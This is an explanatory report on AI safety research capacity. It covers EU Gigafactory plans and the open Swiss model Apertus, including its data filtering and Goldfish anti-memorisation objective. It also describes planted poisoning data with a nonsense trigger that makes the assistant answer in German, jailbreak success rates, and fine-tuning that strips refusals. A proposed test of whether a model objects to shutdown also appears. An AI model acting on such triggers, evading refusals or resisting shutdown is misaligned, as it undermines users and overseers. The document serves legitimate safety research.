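EuroHPC's next project is much larger. On 30 July 2026, it invited bids to build up to seven AI Gigafactories, industrial sites for developing and running very large AI models. Companies will lead the consortia that build them, and public bodies will buy a share of the computing time in advance. Lot 1 of the call covers up to four medium-sized sites, each with the computing power of at least 75,000 H100 GPUs, and Lot 2 covers up to three larger ones with at least 100,000 each.

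A Gigafactory would have at least three or four times the AI computing power of JUPITER. At their minimum size, all seven together would have the computing power of 600,000 H100s, less than a third of Epoch AI's combined estimate for Colossus 2 and Stargate Abilene.

#### Money and deadlines

The Commission expects the sites to attract about €30 billion, with €10 billion from the EU and national governments and the rest from private investors. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out that the EU has firmly committed only about €1 billion so far. This figure is consistent with the funding limits in The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*. In the first phase, the EU can give up to €100 million to each Lot 1 project and up to €200 million to each Lot 2 project, or up to €1 billion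 for all seven. The second phase would add up to €4 billion, depending on the next long-term EU budget.

The project has been delayed several times. The Commission at one point expected to select the sites by the end of 2025, but when the call opened, bids were due on 12 November 2026. In October, the Commission extended the deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to unnamed sources cited by the news agency Europa Press in a report on Infobae.

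The lack of bids may not reflect a lack of interest. The report appeared three weeks before the original deadline, and bidders for contracts of this size often wait until the end. Spain's consortium, for example, had not yet submitted its bid, although the government had already approved €719 million for it. In an earlier round in 2025, the Commission expected four or five expressions of interest and received 77, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon. She called the latest delay "very regrettable" and said member states had asked for time to arrange financing and contracts, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026).

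On 5 November, EuroHPC moved the deadline for Lot 1 to 4 February 2027, so that all member states could complete their budget procedures, and kept the deadline for Lot 2 at 3 December 2026. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) gives both dates. The Spanish legal news site El Derecho has since reported another extension for Lot 2, to 30 December, to give bidders more time to prepare.

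Jan Kavalírek, who works on the Czech bid at the company České Radiokomunikace, told Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita* that another unexpected postponement did not look very professional and that Europe needed to invest instead of waiting for more paperwork.

#### When could researchers use them?

The sites will probably not open before the second half of 2028. The Commission planned to choose the winners in early 2027, and the sites have up to 18 months after contracts are signed to start operating. If the first contracts are signed in spring 2027, that deadline falls in autumn 2028. In November 2026, Virkkunen hoped that projects would start within a year, which could push the opening into 2029. A bidder that can extend an existing building might be quicker. České Radiokomunikace, for example, is already building a large data centre near Prague that it could expand.

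It is also unclear how much of the computing time will reach universities. In answers published before the call, EuroHPC JU said that the EU and the member states would receive a percentage of each site's capacity over five years in exchange for their funding. Each state decides how to use its share, so one government could reserve time for scientists while another gave it all to companies. EuroHPC lists researchers among the intended users but particularly emphasises start-ups and other small firms.

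Where a researcher works will matter more on the Gigafactories than on today's machines. Eighteen EU countries, including Poland, Germany, France, Italy and Spain, have signed the agreement to buy time together. Austria and the Netherlands have not, so researchers in Vienna or Amsterdam would probably depend on the EU's share unless their governments join. EuroHPC intends the Gigafactories for users who live in its participating states, which include Britain, although Britain is not part of the joint purchase. Whether Switzerland is formally a participating state makes little difference to an application today, but it could decide whether Swiss researchers get any time on the Gigafactories.

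## What can be studied with Apertus that other models do not allow?

The Swiss AI Initiative used the public supercomputer Alps to train Apertus, a language model it released in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. It trained each on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages, with about 40 per cent of the text in languages other than English. According to Hernández-Cano and colleagues, nobody had trained a fully open model at this scale before.

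Anyone can download Apertus's weights, checkpoints, training and testing code, and the scripts that rebuild its training text from public sources. Researchers can therefore search that text. In several cases, the Apertus team planted text so that others could look for its effects.

### What the team removed from the training text

Websites use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers (programs that copy web pages) what they may collect. A site that blocks AI crawlers today may have had no such rule when an archive copied its pages in 2015. Developers who respect these files usually follow the rules that applied when the pages were copied. The Apertus team instead applied sites' newer rules to pages that had been copied earlier.

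The Apertus team ranked websites by how much text they had contributed to two large public collections and took the top million English and the top million non-English sites. It then fetched each site's robots.txt as it stood in January 2025. If a site blocked any crawler on a list that included OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's, the team deleted the site's text from every crawl between 2013 and 2024. This removed about 8 per cent of the English tokens and 4 per cent of the non-English tokens. Sites with no available robots.txt stayed in, as did sites too small to make the top million. Because the filter works site by site, it also misses copies of a blocked site's articles on other sites.

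To remove personal data, the team searched for email addresses, IP addresses and international bank account numbers, and replaced each with a neutral marker. The search does not catch names or home addresses. The team did not search code and mathematics because it raised too many false alarms there.

To remove toxic text, the team trained classifiers, small models that score each document, in nine languages. The training examples covered violence, abuse, and prejudice over race, gender, religion and disability. The team then deleted the 5 per cent of documents with the highest scores in each language.

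The team did not run this filter on collections that others had already selected for educational content, which supplied the English web text for the first of five training stages. The filter targets abusive language, so a calm, accurate article on growing a dangerous virus would pass. O'Brien and colleagues filtered such material out of the training data for their much smaller models, but nobody did so for Apertus. A researcher who wants to know what Apertus learned about viruses can search the training text.

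### The Goldfish objective

Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training text, which can expose private data or infringe copyright. A filter on the output leaves the passage in the weights, and fine-tuning can make the model reproduce it again. The team therefore changed the training, using a method that other researchers had proposed in 2024.

Pretraining works by reducing the loss, a number that grows when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. Normally every token counts. The Goldfish objective leaves some of them out:

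loss = −(G₁ log p₁ + G₂ log p₂ + … + G_L log p_L) / (G₁ + G₂ + … + G_L)

Here L is the number of tokens in the sequence, p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token, and so on. Each G is 1 if the token counts toward the loss and 0 if it does not. Ordinary training sets every G to 1, while the Apertus team set about one in fifty to 0. The skipped tokens still serve as context for later ones, but training never corrects the model's predictions of them.

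Whether a token is skipped depends on a fixed calculation on the fifty tokens before it, so the same passage has the same gaps wherever it appears. If the gaps were random, each new copy would fill in most of the gaps left by the last one.

If a passage of 500 tokens, roughly 370 words, appears in 128 documents, training at a skip rate of 2 per cent leaves out the same ten or so tokens every time and uses the other 490 all 128 times. To recite the passage, the model has to predict all ten missing tokens from its general grasp of the language. With a 50 per cent chance of getting each one right, it would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. If the tokens are easy to predict and the chance is 90 per cent, it would succeed about one time in three. Unusual text therefore gets more protection than predictable text.

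#### Does it work?

The team tested the method by inserting passages from Project Gutenberg, a free online library of old books, into the training text between 1 and 128 times each. It then gave the finished models the start of each passage and compared the next 500 tokens they produced with the original. The team scored the match with Rouge-L, the share of the original that the output reproduces in the right order, with gaps allowed. Any two English texts have many words in common, so even a passage the model has never seen scores about 0.18.

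The 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.178 on unseen passages and 0.188 on those that had appeared 128 times. Prompting it with a longer opening excerpt, up to 5,000 tokens, made no difference. Low scores can be misleading because a model that keeps repeating itself also fails to recite the text, and Apertus did tend to do this when it always picked the most likely token. The team therefore ran the test again with some randomness in the choice of token. The output became nearly as varied as the books, and the scores stayed low, at 0.175 and 0.180.

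Of the 10,672 planted passages, 22 scored 0.7 or more. All 22 came from famous works that also appear all over the web, such as Shakespeare's plays, the Bible and the US Constitution. The method failed on these because a fixed calculation places the gaps based on the preceding tokens, so a copy with different line breaks has gaps in different places. With two such versions, training skips only about one token in 2,500 in both, or an average of 0.2 tokens in a passage of 500, so the model usually gets to learn the whole text. The same weakness could affect leaked personal data that people repost in many formats.

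No version of Apertus was trained without the Goldfish objective, so the large run cannot show how much of the result is due to it. The effect can be measured in smaller models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, which the team trained on 83 billion tokens, each with and without the objective. The objective kept recitation low at every size, although the largest of these models still recited slightly more when a passage recurred very often. It did little harm to ability, and at 8 billion parameters the model trained with it did slightly better on almost every test.

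### What the planted data and the checkpoints allow

The team also planted data for research on poisoning, which means adding text to a model's training data to make the model misbehave later. Because the public was going to use Apertus, the team chose harmless poisons. One set of documents contains false claims about Pokémon, with fifty documents for each claim. Another contains fifty conversations, each included twice, in which a user asks a question in English followed by a nonsense string and the assistant replies in German.

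The poisons were added only to Apertus's pretraining data. Anyone can type the trigger string into the finished assistant to see whether the poisoned behaviour survived post-training, then test earlier checkpoints to find when the model learned it. Without Apertus, a group would need its own training run of trillions of tokens to study this at the same scale. The dose is only a hundred conversations in 15 trillion tokens, so a poison that worked would be worrying. Hernández-Cano and colleagues describe the design but give no results.

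Other planted documents describe 100 fictional events, and some of them recur 10, 100 or 1,000 times. Because the events are invented, researchers who ask Apertus about them can trace a correct answer to these documents. This tests whether the model learned the content, which the Rouge-L test cannot do. The distinction matters especially for the Goldfish objective, because a model could lose the exact wording of a dangerous recipe but still know the steps. The team also planted random strings and invented personal details, some with varied openings designed to get round the Goldfish gaps.

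The team changed the mixture of text four times while it trained the larger model, for example by adding more mathematics after 9 trillion tokens. A researcher can compare checkpoints from before and after a change to see how the new text affected the model.

Among the most strongly memorised book passages, the model reproduced more of those inserted in the first 9 trillion training tokens than of those inserted later, in some cases about 50 more tokens out of 500. The model may memorise text more strongly when it appears early in training. But the two sets of passages may also have differed in difficulty, so the result is tentative, and the team calls for further work.

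Researchers can also start a matched experiment from a checkpoint, without pretraining a model themselves. The team took the smaller model after 10 trillion tokens and fine-tuned it on different versions of the same set of example conversations. When it left out conversations with unsuitable licences, the score on a strict version of MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 51 to 25 per cent. The score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, rose from 49 to 52 per cent. A safety group could use the same method to measure the effect of refusal examples.

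### Post-training and the Swiss AI Charter

To make the assistant versions, the team first fine-tuned the models on about four million example conversations, about 47,000 of which came from a set of chat and safety examples. The team then trained the models to prefer better answers to worse ones. For 380,537 prompts on ordinary topics, an existing scoring model rated the answers for qualities such as correctness and harmlessness. For 72,698 prompts on controversial topics, the team wrote its own standard, the Swiss AI Charter.

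The charter has eleven articles in just over two pages and draws on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality and consensus. Article 4 covers preventing harm, including refusing harmful requests. Article 10 requires that humans keep final control and that the system show no interests of its own, "including any form of self-preservation or power-seeking". The team gave the charter to Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which scored how well each answer followed it on a scale from 1 to 9.

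The team also asked 163 Swiss residents whether chatbots should follow each article. On average, 97 per cent of those who took a side agreed. This is weaker evidence for the charter than it seems, because few people would object to preventing harm or being accurate, and the team did not show respondents a rival charter. When asked to rank the articles, respondents put verified facts and sound reasoning well ahead of the rest.

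Reliance on outside models limits how far researchers can trace the assistant's behaviour. Llama and Qwen models wrote many of the answers used in this stage, and models from the same two families scored them. The developers of both families keep their training text secret. If Apertus gives an odd answer to a political question, the cause may lie in Qwen's training, which nobody outside Alibaba can inspect. The base models are better suited to this kind of work.

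Researchers can still experiment on the procedure because the team published its code and data. For example, a group could repeat the last stage without Article 10 and test whether the model becomes more likely to object to being switched off.

### How safe is Apertus?

Apertus's post-training included safety examples, scores for harmlessness and a charter article on refusing harmful requests. LatticeFlow, a company that sells evaluations of AI systems, therefore overstated its case when it claimed that the team filtered the data instead of training the model for safety. The filters could not have replaced safety training, because they did not target dangerous knowledge.

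The Apertus team did not try to make the model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Hernández-Cano and colleagues reason that anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards, so whoever deploys the model has to add filters. They also did not want an over-cautious model that few people would use.

This choice affected the team's results on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests on subjects such as weapons, cybercrime and harassment. A lower score means a safer model.

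| Model | Fully open? | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreaks written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | Yes | 10.3 | 36.2 |
| Apertus 8B | Yes | 16.2 | 39.0 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Yes | 9.7 | 25.1 |
| EuroLLM 22B (preview) | Yes | 5.3 | 8.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 24.7 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | No | 13.1 | 10.1 |

Apertus refuses most harmful requests made without a jailbreak, and does so more reliably than Llama 3.3. Jailbreaks more than triple the harm score of the larger Apertus model. EuroLLM, another fully open European model, does much better both with and without jailbreaks, so openness does not explain Apertus's weakness.

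Most developers concentrate their safety work on English, and users can sometimes get round a refusal by translating the request. The team therefore also tested Apertus in twelve languages with a benchmark that weights harmful answers by severity. On questions about crime, the larger model scored 39 in English, 41 in Bengali and 44 in Korean, where lower is safer. Its scores are fairly even across languages but not low, and they reach 58 for English questions about fairness. The twelve languages are also a small sample of the 149 that the post-training covers.

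The team also tested some risky uses by hand, including weapons, medical disinformation and propaganda in less common languages. It found nothing that it thought justified delaying the release.

The people who built the model ran all these tests. An EPFL laboratory and the United Nations International Computing Centre (UNICC) have also jointly evaluated language model safety. A notice alongside EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes the outcome as a practical framework that others can adapt to test AI systems. EPFL is one of the two universities behind Apertus, so an evaluation of the model by a body with no part in it would still be useful.

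### How the training run went

*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli et al., 2026) reports that the production run for the larger model lasted about three months and used over 6 million GPU hours. The run required about 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well under a tenth of what the largest commercial runs probably used in 2025. The 6 million hours exclude failures and slow early periods. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that a realistic repeat would take 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, or about 8.8 million GPU hours, slightly more than the Initiative allocated to all projects in its third large call.

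Before training began, researchers used the CSCS network to collect robots.txt files, and the volume of requests looked like an attack to internet providers. If the providers had blocked the centre's addresses, scientists in other fields would have lost access to outside services. CSCS has since tightened its procedures and monitoring.

Training speed also fluctuated because thousands of GPUs were reading the 63 terabytes of prepared text at once, so the team moved the text to faster solid-state drives. Some of the problems returned with the smaller model, which processes text faster and so reads more data per second.

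The team also designed a new activation function, a simple formula applied throughout the network, but the standard software failed to compile it. CSCS engineers wrote their own version for the GPUs and then made it about 20 per cent faster.

Other faults were in the system software. A feature of the GPU driver interrupted the processors at random until the engineers switched it off. A bug in the operating system crashed whole nodes until they patched it. On the chips in Alps, the operating system can also take up memory that the GPU needs, so CSCS now checks that at least 90 per cent of it is free before a node joins a job. Failures could still be expected every few hours, so the team saved its progress every 250 training steps.

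Some attempts to improve the training failed. While training the smaller model, the team switched to less precise arithmetic, which was 26 per cent faster. After about 300 billion tokens the loss jumped, and the team went back to an earlier checkpoint. The team also expected the larger model to improve clearly near the end of training, when developers reduce the size of each adjustment to the weights, but it did not. The team suspects that the adjustments had been too small throughout, but did not have time to check.

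A safety group that trains its own models on Alps benefits from the repairs. The last problem is more awkward for research because it may partly explain why the larger Apertus is only modestly better than the smaller one, so comparisons between the two may understate how size affects a behaviour.

### Apertus beside other models

In 2025 the team compared the assistant versions with other models of up to about 70 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four tests. GPQA consists of difficult science questions with four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. INCLUDE tests regional knowledge in 44 languages.

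| Model | MMLU (general knowledge) | MATH (competition problems) | GPQA | INCLUDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 69.6 | 30.8 | 30.6 | 58.2 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 77.9 | 44.3 | 35.0 | 52.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.5 | 60.3 | 59.6 | 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 86.6 | 67.8 | 46.9 | 70.0 |

Apertus performed much worse than other open-weight models of its size, which were themselves not the strongest models available at the time. The team points out that most of those similar-sized models had gone through an extra stage of training on problems with checkable answers, which improves mathematics and coding. The gap hardly affects research on memorisation, filtering or poisoning, but it rules out much of the work on dangerous capabilities. Testing a model that barely beats guessing on hard science questions reveals little about how much a leading model could help someone build a weapon.

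OLMo 2, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI in the United States, is the closest alternative. It is less than half the size of the larger Apertus model and did better on most English tests, but its developers did not design it to be multilingual. OLMo 2 is the better choice for researchers who need the more capable model in English, and Apertus is better for work on other languages, opt-outs or the planted data.

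The Apertus team trained its own design on the exact sequence of tokens from the first 20,000 steps of OLMo 2's training. At 7 billion parameters, the Apertus design reached the same loss as OLMo 2 with 30 per cent fewer tokens. Since both models had the same text in the same order, the gain must come from the design and the training method. This comparison is not possible with Llama or Qwen, because their developers do not publish their training text.

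On 24 July 2026, the universities and CSCS released Apertus 1.5, which accepts images and audio as well as text. According to CSCS (2026), it also reasons better, follows instructions more closely and uses software tools better, but the announcement gives no test scores. Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich, one of the project's leaders, said that Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". Swiss academics can also query the new version through a service at CSCS, without running it themselves. The safety results from 2025 may not hold for this version, because images and audio give users new ways to get harmful requests past a model.

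The team has also released Apertus Mini, a set of 16 small models for modest hardware. To make them, the team used distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, and quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits. A group with a single GPU could use these models to study whether a model still refuses the same requests after such compression.

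## How large an experiment does a public allocation pay for?

Researchers can use Apertus to work out how large a model they can train with a grant of GPU hours, because its developers published the size of each model, the amount of training text and the computing time. At the speed they reached on Alps, a small Swiss grant is enough to train one model of 7 billion parameters. A large grant is enough for about fifteen such models, or for one of 70 billion parameters trained on much less text than Apertus, but even that is far less computing than a commercial frontier run uses.

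### From GPU hours to models

For the larger Apertus model, the standard estimate of 6 × parameters × tokens gives

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Hernández-Cano and colleagues give a slightly higher total than the formula does. Dividing the formula's total by the main run's 6 million GPU hours yields about 1.05 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per GPU hour, or 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per GPU.

Each chip in Alps has a nominal speed of 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, so Apertus trained at about 30 per cent of that speed. The chips run under a power cap that keeps them below their peak. GPUs that share a model also spend part of their time exchanging results, and this takes longer as the group grows. With 4,096 GPUs, each did about 80 per cent of the work it would have done in a group of 32, the smallest group with enough memory to train the model.

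In the team's second campaign, the GPUs sustained between 1.95 and 3.25 × 10¹⁴ operations per second during the main stages of training the larger Apertus 1.5 model, according to EPFL. The first run's rate is therefore realistic, but towards the upper end of this range.

At that rate, one GPU hour trains a 7-billion-parameter model on 25 million tokens, or a 70-billion-parameter model on 2.5 million. The table applies this rate to the available grants, assuming every hour goes into a single successful run.

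| Allocation | GPU hours | Total FLOP | Tokens for a 7B model | Tokens for a 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Swiss project | 32,000 | 3.4 × 10²² | 0.8 trillion | 0.08 trillion |
| EuroHPC AI for Science, lower limit | 80,000 | 8.4 × 10²² | 2 trillion | 0.2 trillion |
| EuroHPC AI for Science, upper limit | 360,000 | 3.8 × 10²³ | 9 trillion | 0.9 trillion |
| Large Swiss project | 500,000 | 5.3 × 10²³ | 12.5 trillion | 1.25 trillion |

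The small Swiss project could train one 7-billion-parameter model on more text than O'Brien and colleagues used for each of theirs, but an experiment on training data needs at least a matched pair of models. Two models of the size O'Brien and colleagues trained would take about 43,000 GPU hours at the Apertus rate, which is more than the grant. Their own runs took about 15,000 GPU hours each, and at that speed a pair would just fit. Whether a small project is enough for a matched pair therefore depends on how efficiently the team's code runs.

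By the same arithmetic, training the six small models on which the Apertus team tested the Goldfish objective needed about 11,000 GPU hours in all, a third of a small grant. Fine-tuning needs far less computing time. A fine-tuning attack that takes a day on two GPUs uses 48 GPU hours, so a small project could run more than 600 of them.

With 500,000 GPU hours, a team could train a 70-billion-parameter model on 1.25 trillion tokens, a twelfth of the text used to train Apertus. The model would probably be weak for its size, and the team would have no second model to compare it with. Smaller models are a better use of the hours. Retraining the 8-billion-parameter Apertus from scratch on all 15 trillion tokens would take about 690,000 GPU hours, which a team could request in a large call. With 500,000 hours, a team could instead train about 23 models like those of O'Brien and colleagues, enough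 to try several filters and repeat each run.

The EuroHPC rows assume chips as fast as those in Alps. This is roughly right for MareNostrum 5, which has H100s, but Leonardo's A100s have about a third of the H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. If a team's code reached the same share of peak speed on both chips, 360,000 GPU hours on A100s would train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 3 trillion tokens instead of 9 trillion. Applicants who compare grants by GPU hours alone could therefore choose the wrong machine.

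### What the estimate leaves out

Repeating the Apertus run would realistically take about 8.8 million GPU hours, including interruptions, instead of 6 million. That lowers the average computing rate by a third, to about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per GPU.

Interruptions had a similar effect on Apertus 1.5, for which the team continued pretraining the original models on new text, images and audio. Failures and scheduling windows split the larger model's three main stages into 101 separate jobs. For about two weeks, another project needed all of Alps, so the Apertus team could train only at night and at weekends. Counting time spent on start-up, saving and stalls, the larger model's effective speed was about 30 per cent below the speed the GPUs sustained while running.

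The formula predicts about 800,000 GPU hours for the larger model's 2 trillion tokens, but the three stages used 1.5 million. For the smaller model's 4 trillion tokens, it predicts about 180,000, and the team used 225,000. A safety group that continues from a published checkpoint can use these figures for planning.

Training on long passages also takes more computation than the formula implies. To predict a token, a model draws on the earlier tokens in the passage, which takes more computation as the passage gets longer. The formula leaves this out because the amount is small for short passages. When the team trained the smaller Apertus 1.5 model on passages of up to 262,144 tokens, the length of several novels, each GPU processed about 700 tokens per second instead of the usual 5,000 or so. That stage covered only 60 billion tokens but used about 20,000 GPU hours, nearly two-thirds of a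 small Swiss grant.

The estimate also omits reinforcement learning, the stage in which developers reward a model's good answers. Generating the answers takes GPU time, and a model may attempt each problem many times. Evaluation adds more, especially when researchers test every checkpoint. Preparing the text takes little computing time. Coles and colleagues report that converting the whole Apertus collection into tokens took about 60 node hours once the team had found the best settings, although it slowed the shared storage for other users.

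Together, these extras can use more GPU hours than the training itself. CSCS allocated 9 million GPU hours to the Apertus 1.5 project, while the logged training runs used about 2 million. The remainder had to cover post-training, evaluation, experiments with different designs, and reserved time when chips sat idle. A safety group that reuses a tested recipe would need much less preparation than a team adding images and audio to a model for the first time. Even so, a group with 32,000 GPU hours would do well to plan to train one 7-billion-parameter model on about half a trillion tokens, which leaves roughly a third of the grant for restarts and testing.

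### What the hours are worth

Cloud prices per GPU hour vary with the chip, the supplier and the length of the contract. The winners of the MeluXina award valued their grant at an amount equivalent to $1.25 per GPU hour, assuming four GPUs per node. Alps has newer chips than MeluXina, so comparable ones would probably cost more to rent. The second column of prices below assumes an illustrative $3 per GPU hour, not a quoted price.

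| Computing time | At $1.25 per GPU hour | At $3 per GPU hour |
|---|---|---|
| Small Swiss project (32,000 hours) | $40,000 | $96,000 |
| Large Swiss project (500,000 hours) | $625,000 | $1.5 million |
| The Initiative's yearly target (10 to 20 million hours) | $12.5 to 25 million | $30 to 60 million |

It is unclear whether the Apertus 1.5 project's 9 million hours count towards the yearly target. If they do, they could take up much of a year's supply.

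For most academics, even the small grant is a lot of computing power. Most of the language researchers surveyed in 2023 had fewer than eight GPUs. Someone with two GPUs would need to run them nonstop for almost two years to match the grant's 32,000 GPU hours. Seven GPUs running all year would in theory deliver nearly twice that many, but researchers usually share such machines with colleagues. The survey is three years old and covers a single field, so it gives only a rough picture of what safety researchers have today.

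A supercomputer also allows researchers to use many GPUs at once. On 128 GPUs, 32,000 GPU-hours take about ten days, so a group can find a mistake and try again within the same grant. A group with seven GPUs could not train a model the size of the larger Apertus, because it would not fit in the GPUs' memory.

### How far away is the frontier?

As of September 2026, the largest known training run listed by Epoch AI was for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 80 times as much as the Apertus run. A large Swiss project of 500,000 GPU hours provides about a thousandth of the computing power used to train Grok 4.

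The table shows how long several training runs would take if one team could use every chip in Alps without interruption and train at the rate of the first Apertus run. The other estimates come from a separate list by Epoch AI.

| Model | Estimated FLOP | Time on the whole of Alps |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 23 days |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 months |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 months |
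| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 years |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 4.7 years |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5 years |

If the Initiative put 20 million GPU hours, the top of its yearly target, into one model, it could just match the estimated training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Running all of Alps for a year would provide about 10²⁶ FLOP. According to Epoch AI, Grok 3 was the first model known to exceed that level, in February 2025, and on current trends about 30 models will have done so by the start of 2027.

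Epoch AI (2026) finds that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continues, a grant of a fixed number of GPU hours will cover only a fifth as much of a frontier training run each year as it did the year before, unless the centres install faster chips.

The training runs possible on public machines are closer in size to those used for open-weight models. Qwen2.5 72B, which did much better than Apertus on the general tests, took about 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, only a quarter more than Apertus by the standard formula. Most of the difference in ability must come from factors other than the amount of pretraining, such as the choice of text or the post-training. A European university group can therefore build a model of this class with an exceptional allocation, but not with an ordinary large grant.

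#### How reliable are the estimates?

Epoch AI can estimate training compute with the standard formula when a developer publishes the number of parameters and tokens, as Meta did for Llama 3.1. Otherwise, it may work from the number of chips and the length of the run, as it did for GPT-4. For some closed models it has neither, so it fits a curve to the test scores of models whose training compute is known and reads off the value that matches the closed model's scores.

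Epoch AI tested this method on models with known figures and found it was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen2.5 72B, it gave nearly twice the true value. The method does not work for reasoning models, which gain much of their ability from extra computation while they answer. Epoch AI labels its figure for Claude Opus 4 "speculative", and the true number could be a third as large.

There may be no reliable estimate for any closed model released in 2026, but two posts on the forum LessWrong offer informal guesses. *My picture of the present in AI* suggests about 10²⁷ FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Mythos and for an OpenAI model known as Spud, based on the electrical power that each company probably had in late 2025. It assumes that about 200,000 H100s, or their equivalent, trained for three months at 40 per cent of their peak speed, which gives 1.3 × 10²⁷. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*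 uses the same figure, probably for Mythos 5. Such a run would take about 13 years on Alps. The result depends directly on the assumed number of chips and length of training, which the companies have not confirmed.

#### Experiments instead of final runs

AI companies use their computers for more than final training runs. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into experiments. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said on a podcast quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that developers want to be sure they have the right method before they pay for a long pretraining run.

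Academic experiments on Alps are closer to this preliminary work than to the training of Grok 4, and small models can be useful for it. The companies can run far more of these experiments, however. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents available at the end of 2025 (plausible range 1.25 to 2.2 million). Each chip in Alps counts as roughly one H100, so OpenAI had about 160 times the computing power of Alps. About half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went into research and training. At that share, its research machines would use up a 500,000-hour grant in about half an hour.

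## Which safety questions require training a model from the start?

Researchers can attack, inspect and further train a finished model they download, but to find out how different training text would have changed it, they have to train a second model from the start. Since 2025 several groups have trained such models, mostly to test whether safety built in during pretraining is harder to remove than safety added afterwards.

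Post-training uses a fairly small dataset and often changes the weights only slightly, as Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Native Safety Travel?*. A model may therefore learn to refuse while little else in it changes, and later training on something unrelated, such as mathematics, can overwrite the refusals. Pretraining gives a model nearly all of its abilities, so the hypothesis is that behaviour learned at that stage should be harder to remove.

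To test what makes a model keep its refusals longer, researchers need matched models, which have the same design, number of training tokens and post-training, and differ only in the feature under study. Existing models such as Llama and Qwen differ in design, training text, length of training and post-training, and any of these could explain why one keeps its refusals longer. Even matched models differ a little by chance, because training starts from random weights. A careful study would therefore train each version several times, which multiplies the computing time needed.

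### Rewriting harmful text instead of deleting it

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes matched models with 1.7 billion parameters, each trained on 600 billion tokens. Most of the team worked at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States. They first built classifiers that score web documents from 0 (harmless) to 5, using 10,000 examples labelled by GPT-4. One candidate, a small Llama model, gave a 4 to an article about motorised sunglasses because it detected a "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure". The team chose two other classifiers and used the higher of their scores, because they preferred false alarms to missed harmful documents.

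A language model rewrote documents with scores of 1 to 3 so that they explained the risks. A web page offering postcards of a 1920 lynching, for example, became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what the pictures show. The worst documents, with scores of 4 and 5, became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. The team then turned these dialogues into articles explaining why the requests were wrong, and called this moral education.

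Finally, the team scattered a special marker through harmful passages so that the model learned to associate the marker with harmful text. A method called SafeBeam uses this association. While the model writes, SafeBeam keeps several possible continuations and, at each step, discards the half most likely to lead to the marker.

All the models then had the same post-training, which included examples of refusals, and one round of fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows how many harmful requests each model complied with after this fine-tuning. Each row from the third onwards adds something to the row above.

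| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8 |
| Harmless documents only (score 0) | 43.8 |
| Plus rewritten documents | 33.6 |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1 |
| Plus moral education | 20.0 |
| Plus the marker and SafeBeam | 8.4 |

Before the models were trained on mathematics, nearly all harmful requests failed on every model, so a test at that point would have shown no benefit from the different pretraining. Deleting the harmful text from the pretraining data made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues suggest this is because a model that has never seen such material doesn't learn how to respond to it.

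The marker gives the most direct test of the hypothesis, because the team also tried introducing it only in post-training. That model complied with about 30 per cent of harmful requests after the mathematics, nearly four times as many as the model that had seen the marker throughout pretraining. However, anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without SafeBeam, so the 20 per cent in the row above is probably the fairer figure for an open-weight model.

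The safer models lost almost nothing in general ability. The model with refusals and moral education averaged 42.9 per cent on nine standard tests, and the one trained on ordinary web text averaged 42.8 per cent. But a year later, Shang and colleagues compared SafeLM, the finished model from this work, with SmolLM2, an ordinary model of the same size and design. SafeLM averaged 27 per cent on four tests, and SmolLM2 averaged 48 per cent. They concluded that safety pretraining may reduce general ability.

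But SafeLM and SmolLM2 differ in more than their safety measures. On MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, SafeLM scored 27 per cent in their experiment and SmolLM2 almost 50. Maini and colleagues' matched model from Carnegie Mellon, trained on ordinary web text without any safety measures, had also scored only 27 per cent. Without that result, it would have looked as though the safety measures caused the gap. SmolLM2 most likely scored higher because its developers trained it on far more text.

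### When should the safety text start?

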